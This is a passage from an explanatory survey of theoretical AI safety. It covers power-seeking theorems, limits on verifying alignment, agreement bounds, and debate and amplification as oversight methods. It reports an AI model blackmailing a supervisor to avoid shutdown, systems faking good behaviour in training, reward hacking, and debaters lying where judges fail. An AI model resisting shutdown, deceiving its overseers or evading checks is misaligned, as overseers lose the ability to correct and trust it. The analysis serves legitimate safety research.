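Krakovna and Kramar turn this proportion into a probability by assuming that the agent learns a goal and that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the compatible set. They also assume a finite number of states and actions, a high discount factor and no negative rewards. The last assumption matters because an agent that expected negative rewards at every step might shut down to avoid them.

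### What the counts leave out

These theorems describe tendencies, so none of them rules out a safe agent. Even if 999 in every 1,000 arrangements favour continuing, a developer who could choose the agent's reward function could pick the remaining one. That agent might be useless, but the theorems do not distinguish useful reward functions from useless ones.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "most" is an unweighted count of arrangements, some of which may be more likely than others in practice. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

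The important question is therefore which goals training produces. Suppose that 99 possible goals favour continuing for each one that favours shutdown, and that all are equally likely at first. If each training example ruled out half of the remaining goals that favour continuing and none that favour shutdown, shutdown would be the likelier choice after seven examples and more than 99% likely after fourteen. If the examples had no bearing on the new situation, the odds would stay at 99 to 1 against shutdown, however many examples there were. Training could also rule out goals that favour shutdown, which would make shutdown less likely.

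Thorstad argues that training affects how a model behaves in new situations. Someone who finds a pet albino snake unattended will probably walk away, even if they have never seen one before. The fact that they could also steal it, kill it or scare children with it hardly changes this. But if every goal compatible with training were equally likely, a model that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have learned nothing about albino ones, and each extra option would make it less likely to walk away. Thorstad replies that leading models learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to unfamiliar cases. A model might similarly learn from familiar shutdown requests how to respond to an unfamiliar one.

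This objection does not invalidate the proof, and Krakovna and Kramar themselves call for work that relaxes the assumption. Their CoinRun example also shows that an agent can generalise incorrectly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) accepts that this happens but says that no known case comes close to the failure needed for catastrophe, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

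*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues informally that training might favour power-seeking. A system with harmful goals might behave well in training because it predicts that its supervisors would penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce the harmful goals that motivated its good behaviour. After training, it could pursue power more openly. If this happens often, the equal-likelihood assumption may underestimate the danger. But the argument starts with a system that already has harmful goals and understands its situation, so it does not show how often training produces such systems.

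This argument and Thorstad's objection both imply that the equal-likelihood assumption is wrong, but in opposite directions, and the count cannot show which is right.

### What follows if goals are random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and asks whether the instrumental convergence thesis follows. Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. For example, a billion dollars would help with many projects, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and they would probably fail.

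In Gallow's model, each possible world has a random value to the agent. These values are independent and distributed symmetrically around the same average. Gallow proves that in a one-off decision, for any two acts whose expected consequences differ, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' result because their agent makes another choice after it decides to continue. If chance picked one of nine end states for it, the agent would prefer continuing over shutting down half the time under Gallow's assumptions. If the agent could pick from the nine itself, and all ten end states, including shutdown, were equally likely to be the best, it would continue 90% of the time.

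Gallow accepts a tendency towards acts that allow more choices later. The model also yields tendencies towards preserving one's desires and towards leaving less to chance. The last tendency arises because an act's expected utility averages the values of its possible outcomes. If those values are independent and normally distributed, the expected utility of an act with ten equally likely outcomes varies only about a third as much as that of an act with one certain outcome, so the ten-outcome act is less often the best option and less often the worst.

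Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. Keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive might even leave more to chance than destroying it. The tendency to preserve desires is also disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

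In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow asked critics of this way of assigning probabilities to desires which distribution they would use instead. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) avoids choosing one by proving theorems that hold for every probability distribution that treats outcomes symmetrically, rules out no range of utility functions, and gives zero probability to an agent being indifferent between all outcomes.

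Tarsney measures power by the set of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one option makes available every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the other option's set in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Survival usually meets at least the first condition, because a surviving agent can choose to do nothing and so, with some idealisation, produce the same results as a destroyed one.

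Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow distinguishes a world in which the agent survives and does nothing from one in which it is destroyed, and the agent may value the two differently. In an idealised case, Tarsney treats both as the same outcome, so survival only adds options.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent will probably choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. Two agents would value these options as follows:

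| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily satisfied agent takes the first option and the demanding agent takes the second. To predict which choice is more likely, an observer needs to know which kind of goal is more common. The prediction is easier if the agent has a chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because an agent with almost any goal would find that attractive.

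Tarsney's distributions are more general than a uniform count, but they still treat all outcomes symmetrically. Training is supposed to break that symmetry by making some outcomes more attractive than others. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems resemble random ones.

### From keeping options open to taking control

Even an agent that seeks power may not want much of it, or may not want to take it from people. Thorstad separates three easily confused claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, for example, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. People have several goals, some of which count against harming others.

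The theorems have little bearing on the third claim. In the example with n + 1 end states, an agent "seeks power" even if it avoids shutdown only to reach a harmless end state. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when such agents tend to disempower others. Tarsney gives an example in which one person's power does not come at another's expense. If a group of friends is ordering pizza and all of them would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, each has complete power over the order.

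Thorstad also doubts that a capable system would pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm. Stuart Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer treatments. When Thorstad described such a plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

However, a model's answer to a hypothetical question is limited evidence of how it would act. Thorstad describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a capable model may use harmful means to avoid shutdown, though one artificial test does not show that such behaviour is common.

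How much risk an agent would take to gain power also depends on what it expects to get otherwise. Suppose an agent values its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and an attempt to gain absolute power will bring about one or the other. An agent that expects 0.5 without the attempt will accept any risk of failure below 50%, while one that expects 0.95 will accept only a risk below 5%. Tarsney thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power is more than enough to worry about, and that the most useful thing to calculate would be the chance that it tries when success is unlikely and failure would leave it much worse off. That calculation would require a well-supported estimate of which goals such an agent is likely to have.

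## Limits on verifying alignment and agreeing on values

Developers would not need to estimate which goals training tends to produce if they could prove that a particular system is safe. Several researchers have used results from computer science to argue that there is no general method for proving this.

### Why no algorithm can check every program

The standard proof that the halting problem is undecidable starts by supposing that some checker can always tell whether a program halts. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, runs forever if the result is "halts", and stops if the result is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program, so no such checker exists.

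Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, extends this to almost every question about behaviour. Any property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. The theorem therefore applies to "never prints a swear word" but not to "has fewer than 100 lines".

The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Given any program T, one can write a new program that runs T without printing anything and then prints a swear word. The new program prints a swear word exactly when T halts, so anyone who could always tell which programs never print one could solve the halting problem. For other properties, the new program ends by imitating another program instead of printing a swear word. The imitated program is chosen to have the property if a program that silently runs forever lacks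 it, and to lack the property otherwise.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same argument to harm. An ideal containment system would run every harmless program and block every harmful one, so it would have to decide whether any given program, with any given input, will harm people. The paper describes a program that runs another program, T, and then carries out a harmful routine. T by itself cannot affect the outside world, so the combined program causes harm exactly when T halts. Since no algorithm can decide whether every such T halts, none can decide which programs are harmful, and perfect containment is impossible.

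This proof does not assume that the program is intelligent. It applies equally to spreadsheet macros, which people use every day without a general method for deciding which are harmful.

### Checking neural networks

Rice's theorem applies to systems that are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because they read a limited amount of text at once and store numbers with limited precision. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a very small network, with four units per layer, can be Turing-complete if its output repeatedly becomes its next input. However, the construction needs unlimited precision, because it encodes the computation in the digits of numbers between 0 and 1.

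For networks that are not Turing-complete, the obstacle is how long verification takes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast (polynomial-time) method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as school timetabling. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists for any NP-hard problem. Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking simple properties of a common type of feed-forward network, in which information passes through the layers once, is NP-complete and therefore NP-hard.

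Each unit in such a network outputs its input if the input is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the rest is simple algebra. But 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible patterns, and every known method has to search exponentially many of them in the worst case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. As Großmann points out, these are worst-case results, so they do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

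Agarwal combines these facts into a trilemma. A checker is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it approves every aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that no checker can be all three, but that any two are possible:

| Properties | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Exact solvers, such as Marabou | Running time can grow exponentially |
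| Sound and tractable | Calculating a guaranteed range for the network's outputs | Some safe systems get no certificate |
| Complete and tractable | Approving every system | Unsafe systems get a certificate |

Part of the argument is that a fast checker can try only finitely many inputs. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so a tester can distinguish them only by trying an input in that range. But a checker that could read the system's parameters would look up θ, and an outside tester who knew the 0.05 limit could try that value as an input. The argument therefore identifies a limit on testing from the outside, but does not show that a checker with access to the network must fail.

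Agarwal also trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A sound, fast method certified this for a square covering 49% of the region, but could not certify it for one covering 64%. The network's accuracy was only 95%, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 somewhere in the larger square, in which case withholding the certificate was correct.

### What evidence can confirm

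Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper who reads the code of programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs, and every verdict needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle proves what certificates can establish about three rules:

| Rule | Can certificates identify every violation? | Can certificates identify every compliant program? |
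|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever a secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The gatekeeper can easily certify a violation of the first rule by running the program up to the step that breaks the rule. Compliance is harder to certify because, however long the program has run safely, its next step might be the forbidden one. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe would prove the conjecture, which is still an open problem.

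Any sound rulebook also omits a safe program that is built from the rulebook itself. This program searches the rulebook for a certificate that the program is safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound rulebook cannot contain such a certificate, so the search never ends and the program is safe. Adding the program as a special case produces a new rulebook, which omits a different safe program.

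If programs may run for only T steps, the gatekeeper can check each one by running it for T steps, but no checker that is always correct can be much faster. A program could run a much faster checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, making the prediction wrong. The same argument applies to real computers, which have finite memory. A program that uses m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states, so its safety is decidable, but in the worst case a checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps.

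Such cases seem to be rare unless someone constructs them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% performed the forbidden operation. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a test of 128 steps or more missed none. Tests could miss a much larger share of unsafe programs if a capable AI wrote them to get past the gatekeeper.

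### Building a system that can be checked

The undecidability theorems concern methods for checking all programs, and the main reply to them is that engineers need only one program they can verify. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof applies only to the problem of checking arbitrary programs. An engineer can write a program together with a proof that it is safe, and reject any design without such a proof.

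In Pérez-Acle's formal description of this option, the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and no program it must refuse. It may reject safe programs that nobody needs. The eBPF verifier, for instance, admits extensions to an operating system's core only if it can prove them safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues object that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas they expect a superintelligent machine to use a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. But people can prove many individual programs correct even when they are written in a Turing-complete language. The objection is stronger for an AI that runs any code it receives, because no algorithm can decide for every possible piece of code whether running it would cause harm. The AI's designers would therefore have to restrict what the code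 can do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues more broadly that designers cannot maximise both how general a system is and how far they can certify it.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting how developers build AI systems. Developers start with components that provably have some property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it, so every resulting system has the property too. This method works for halting, because a program that runs one halting program after another also halts. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), gives the example of feed-forward networks, which always halt because they perform a fixed number of operations.

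Harmlessness is harder to preserve. One program might copy medical records into a shared folder, and another might publish whatever is in that folder. Each could be harmless on its own, but together they would leak the records.

Halting guarantees that each run produces an output someone can check, though it does not make a system safe. The earlier version assumes a judge function that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If inputs have a fixed length, a checker could in principle run the network on every input and apply the judge function to each result, but this is as impractical as building a lookup table with a row for every input. A more practical option is to apply the judge function while the system is in use and block any output that fails. Developers then won't know in advance how often the system will produce a usable output. They also have to define the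 judge function, which the earlier version calls the main difficulty in practice.

Nayebi restricts the period being checked instead of the agent's design. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility, because the agent could be one that misbehaves only if a given program halts. But an auditor can examine the agent's first H steps, and Nayebi states that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. The audit can also keep the model's weights and users' data private.

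An audit based on sampling can't establish that an agent's probability of misbehaving is exactly zero. If an agent misbehaves in one run in a million, an auditor who watches 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Sampling can realistically show only that misbehavior is probably rarer than some chosen rate. A fast exact test is also unlikely to exist. An agent could guess randomly at the solution to a logic puzzle and misbehave only if the guess is correct. Its probability of misbehaving would then be zero only if the puzzle had no solution, and deciding whether such puzzles have a solution is NP-hard.

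Nayebi's approach also gives up any guarantee after step H. Nayebi has in mind a horizon H of thousands of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), about the length of a modern safety test. An agent that works for hours could pass this audit and misbehave later.

### How much communication agreement takes

All of these checks need a definition of acceptable behaviour, and people and AI systems may disagree on one. Nayebi (2026) asks how much they would have to communicate to reach agreement in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents begin with different beliefs about which state the world is in, and exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of each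 objective differ by at most ε.

For example, a doctor and an AI system might both estimate how much a treatment would help a patient. The states are the conditions the patient might have. The doctor has examined the patient and the system has data from clinical trials, so they start with different estimates. If ε is 0.01, they keep exchanging messages until their estimates differ by no more than 0.01.

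Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method of reaching agreement requires the agents to exchange on the order of

MN² log(1/ε)

bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, 100 objectives, 10 agents and an ε of 0.01 give 100 × 10² × 6.64, or about 66,000 bits. That is about 8 kilobytes, the size of a few pages of plain text.

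This lower bound therefore becomes a serious obstacle only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous. With 10 agents and the same ε, the bound would reach one terabyte at about 12 billion objectives. Nayebi mentions that there could be a separate objective for almost every state of the world, which could make M astronomically large. The practical advice is to agree on a small set of values, as in Nayebi's design for a corrigible agent with five utilities. For five objectives and two agents, the formula gives only 133 bits.

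Other bounds grow with the number of states. One covers a narrower class of methods, in which each bit of a message can change the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first construct a shared set of starting beliefs in a particular way. For certain patterns of initial knowledge, they must exchange on the order of

MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))

bits, where ν measures how far apart their initial beliefs are. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts about the world give about a billion states. If ν is 0.5, then 100 objectives and 10 agents need about 5 × 10¹² bits, or two thirds of a terabyte. A hundred facts would raise this to about 6 × 10³³ bits.

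The dependence on D comes from the different starting beliefs. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that agents with the same starting beliefs can agree after a number of messages that does not depend on D. People and AI systems might also avoid needing so many messages by ignoring most facts, since few of them affect any particular decision.

Nayebi also gives a method by which ideal agents always reach agreement, using on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With δ = 0.1, the second term alone is 10¹⁹ in the example with 100 objectives and 10 agents. The general lower bound for the same example is 66,000 bits, so the two results leave open whether agreement would be easy or impractically slow.

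Agents with limited computing power face a further problem because they learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. If two agents disagree only about an event that happens once in a million samples, they need about a million samples to discover the disagreement. Nayebi chooses an event with a probability of about e⁻ᴰ, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with D. When D is 100, it exceeds 10⁴³.

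Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, is inevitable somewhere in a large state space, and that developers should focus on the states that matter most for safety. The advice is sensible, but the bound is weaker evidence for it than it may seem, because objectives lie between 0 and 1 and an event with a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ has almost no effect on their average value. Such an event matters only if the objective gives rare disasters special weight, which Nayebi's model allows.

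Agreement is also only part of alignment. Agents in the model report their estimates honestly, whereas a real system might not. The agents could agree on a mistaken estimate. An AI could also agree with people about what is good without acting on it.

### Combining values that conflict

The bound's N² term comes from the requirement that every pair of agents agree. With 100 objectives, 8 billion people and an ε of 0.01, the bound is about 4 × 10²² bits. Societies usually avoid that requirement by combining conflicting views through a procedure such as voting, which is subject to Arrow's theorem.

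Eckersley is concerned with similar theorems in ethics, including ones about populations of different sizes. Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox illustrates the problem. Imagine a million people with excellent lives, each worth 100 points, and consider three judgments:

1. Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse.
2. If the population stays the same size, making it both more equal and better off in total is an improvement.
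3. A vast population with lives barely worth living is not better than a million people with excellent lives.

By the first judgment, adding a million people with lives worth 10 points each does not make the outcome worse. Giving all 2 million people lives worth 60 points then raises the total from 110 million to 120 million points, which is better by the second judgment. Each round of these two steps doubles the population and multiplies the value of each life by 0.6. After nine rounds, there are 512 million people with lives worth about 1 point each, and the two judgments imply that this is better than the original population. That contradicts the third judgment, so no consistent ranking satisfies all three.

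Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single fixed objective. One alternative is to spread probability over several rankings. The argument above uses nineteen comparisons, two in each of the nine rounds and one at the end, and every consistent ranking violates at least one of them. A system could therefore give all nineteen comparisons a probability of up to about 95% each, but it could not be certain of them all. It would still need a way to choose an action when its rankings disagree.

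Current training methods face a related problem because developers usually combine many people's judgments into one reward function. Großmann, who argues that alignment is not well defined, cites a 2024 paper by Ge and colleagues showing that standard ways of combining these judgments can violate basic consistency axioms.

Restricting the task can avoid these conflicts. A system that assigns hospital beds to existing patients never has to compare populations of different sizes, so the mere addition paradox does not arise. Arrow's theorem could still apply if the system combines the rankings of several doctors. But if the only question is how many beds to reserve for emergencies, a majority winner exists as long as each doctor has a favorite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it in either direction, as in the drilling example. A system that advises governments on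 climate or family policy cannot use the same restriction, because its advice may affect how many people are born.

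## Debate and amplification with unlimited computing power

Some tasks are so large that people can neither define a good result precisely nor recognise one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Developers often train AI systems to produce answers that human judges reward. If the judges cannot check the answers, they may reward ones that only look good.

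Debate and amplification are two proposals for helping weak judges. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018 and used complexity theory to work out how much a weak judge could achieve with this help.

### Provers, verifiers and memory

In complexity theory, an interactive proof is an exchange between a powerful prover that may lie and a weaker verifier that finally accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Completeness and soundness, introduced above for checkers, have counterparts here. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines completeness to mean that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a correct answer, and soundness to mean that no cheating prover can convince it of an incorrect one, except with small probability. In alignment, the prover is an AI system and the verifier is a person or a weaker AI system.

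The simplest proof is a single message, such as a filled-in grid showing that a sudoku has a solution. The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have proofs like this that can be checked quickly. Other questions seem to have no such proof. Showing that Black can win from some position in Go, for example, requires an answer to each of White's many possible replies, not just one good move.

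PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting to 2¹⁰⁰, for example, takes about 10³⁰ steps but only about 100 bits of memory. PSPACE includes every question in NP, because an algorithm can try each possible proof in turn and reuse the same memory. It also includes the question of whether a player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

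### Two debaters and a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) adds a second prover that argues against the first. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to compare every destination or hear every argument, because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest objection to the other's last statement.

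To find out how powerful this method could be, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and assume that both debaters play perfectly. Alice defends the answer "yes" and Bob defends "no". If only Alice makes a statement, x, Alice can win exactly when H accepts some x, which gives the class NP. If Bob can reply with y, Alice needs an x that H accepts whatever y is. With more turns, Alice can win exactly when this formula is true:

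∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Here q is the question, ∃ means "for some" and ∀ means "for every". Alice chooses the values marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀. The proof that debate can answer every question in PSPACE has three steps:

1. By a textbook theorem, every question in PSPACE has a formula of this form that is true exactly when the answer is "yes". The number of turns is polynomial and H runs in polynomial time.
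2. If the formula is true, Alice can choose an x₀ that keeps the rest true whatever Bob does, and can do the same at every later turn. Alice therefore wins.
3. If the formula is false, Bob has a reply to every choice by Alice that keeps it false. Bob therefore wins.

Debate of this kind cannot decide questions outside PSPACE, because an algorithm could go through all possible debates one at a time, storing only the current debate and the best result so far at each turn. Optimal debate before a polynomial-time judge therefore decides exactly the questions in PSPACE.

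### Finding one false step among a million

Suppose a computation starts with the number 1, and each step triples the number and keeps the last two digits. After eight steps the result is 61, but Alice claims it is 71. The judge has time to check only one step.

1. Bob disputes the claim, so Alice has to give the number after four steps. Alice gives 81, which is correct, and Bob disputes the second half.
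2. Alice gives 29 as the number after six steps, which is also correct, and Bob disputes the last two steps.
3. The correct number after seven steps is 87, but that would lead to 61. To defend 71, Alice gives 57. Bob disputes the step from 29 to 57, and the judge works out that 3 × 29 = 87, so Alice loses.

No other choice of midpoints would have let Alice win. If a stretch of the computation does not lead from its first number to its last, at least one of its halves is also wrong, and Bob can choose that half. If Alice had told the truth, both halves would have been correct every time, and Bob would have lost.

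Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a computation of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps needs 20 rounds, and the judge checks only one step. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, which in general requires him to run the whole computation.

Irving and colleagues note that this method fails if the computation involves chance, because Alice can choose the random outcomes. For example, she could claim that a coin landed heads twenty times in a row, which has a probability of about one in a million, and no single toss would look suspicious. The theorem still holds if the question fixes the random numbers in advance, but they doubt that real systems could learn to debate in this way.

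### Amplification

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of an AI assistant answer them, and combines the answers. If the copies split their questions in the same way, the questions form a tree, with the original at the top and questions simple enough to answer directly at the bottom. For example, "what is the number after 1,048,576 steps?" splits into two questions about 524,288 steps each, where the second starts from the answer to the first. Twenty levels down, the tree has 1,048,576 questions about a single step.

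It would be too expensive to work through such a tree for every question. Christiano and colleagues therefore train the assistant to give the final answer directly, a process known as distillation. Training alternates between two activities:

1. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current assistant.
2. Developers train the assistant to predict the answers that the person and the copies reached together.

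At first the assistant's answers are useless, so the assistant can learn only what the person does without help, such as a single step of the computation. The person can then answer a two-step question by asking the assistant about one step at a time, and the assistant learns to answer two-step questions directly. In the ideal case, each round doubles the number of steps, so 20 rounds after learning a single step, the assistant can answer questions about 1,048,576 steps. To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

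The idealised version assumes that the person is a polynomial-time algorithm and that distillation introduces no errors. Trees of polynomial depth can then answer exactly the questions in PSPACE. Suppose each value in the debate formula is a single bit. The person can split the formula into one question for x₀ = 0 and another for x₀ = 1, and answer "yes" if either answer is "yes". For values marked ∀, both answers must be "yes". Conversely, an algorithm can work through any such tree one branch at a time, storing only the questions and answers on the path from the top to its current position.

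A debate follows only one path through the tree, so it can be much shorter. If a judge can compare any two of 1,024 holiday destinations, a debate can find the best one in two statements, because Alice names a destination and Bob will name a better one if it exists. Amplification that splits the list in half each time needs a tree ten levels deep. Irving and colleagues add that amplification can match debate here if the model that asks the subquestions is trained to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

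Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 links. The assistant trained by amplification learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm did the splitting, so the experiment does not show that people can split messy real questions into parts they can judge. There is also no proof that small errors will not accumulate in a large tree of sub-questions.

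### Human judgment as an oracle

When theorists treat a person's judgment as an oracle, the judge and the debaters can all query it. A proof relativizes if it holds no matter which oracle the computation can query.

The proof of the debate theorem relativizes because it does not depend on how H works internally. Two debaters who disagree about the result of a million human judgments can narrow their dispute to a single judgment, and the judge then needs to ask a person for only that one.

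In 1992 Adi Shamir published the theorem IP = PSPACE, which shows that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any question in PSPACE. This might seem to make the second debater unnecessary. The proof translates logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These expressions can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as 5 or 12, so the verifier can test the prover's claims at random numbers. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree at no more than 10 points. If the verifier does arithmetic with remainders after division by the prime 1,009 and picks one of the 1,009 possible values at random, a false claim about such a polynomial passes the test less than 1% of the time.

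This proof does not relativize. A computer stores a contract as a string of 0s and 1s, and a person can judge whether the contract is fair, but the question is meaningless if one of the digits is a 5. The verifier therefore cannot run the test on a computation that consults human judgment.

A different proof would not solve the problem in general. Suppose a computation asks a person 1,048,576 questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Changing any one answer changes the result, so a verifier facing a single untrusted prover would have to check them all. In a debate, Bob could find a false answer and use the halving method to lead the judge to it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no single-prover method works efficiently for every computation with an oracle, but gives methods for computations that can tolerate some wrong answers.

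Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers an interactive proof result relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. This is because the verifier will often be a person, who can be questioned but whose judgment cannot be translated into arithmetic. This rule of thumb matters less for tasks that a computer can check without human judgment, such as formal mathematical proofs. Relativizing is also not sufficient for relevance, because a theorem can relativize and still assume debaters far more powerful than any real system.

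### From optimal play to real debaters

The debate theorem would apply to real AI systems only if four premises held:

1. The debaters have unlimited computing power.
2. They play at equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing strategy.
3. The judge is reliable.
4. It is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

No real system has the unlimited computing power that the original debate theorem assumes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the theorem requires the honest debater to be able to simulate an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this assumption too strong because a real debater may not be able to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

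Training may not reach an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. The theorem also does not cover debaters that are only close to equilibrium.

The third premise is very demanding, because a dishonest debater can choose where to lie. Suppose a judge assesses 99.9% of steps correctly but would accept a false result for the rest. A computation of 1,048,576 steps then contains about 1,000 steps where a lie would succeed. Alice can lie at one of them and calculate correctly from there. Since every other step is correct, the halving method leads to the one false step, which the judge accepts. The theorem avoids this problem because H can be an algorithm chosen to suit the question, but developers cannot choose how human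 judgment works.

Irving and colleagues call the fourth premise their central claim and say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. In the theorem, it follows from the other three, because Bob has a winning reply to every false claim. With human judges it could fail if, for example, the judge already believes the lie. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges or training people to judge better, and avoiding questions that people cannot judge reliably.

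### Experiments with weak judges

In 2018 language models could not yet debate well in words, so Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and each committed to a digit, one correct and one incorrect. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose pixels that would mislead the judge, but could not alter any.

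| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

The honest debater won less often when the liar did not have to commit to one digit. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won only 59.7% of games with four pixels and 74.4% with six. The debaters chose their moves by searching ahead with full access to the judge, so the experiment approximated optimal play and did not test whether debaters can learn it. Their advantage over the judge came from seeing more of the image rather than from reasoning better.

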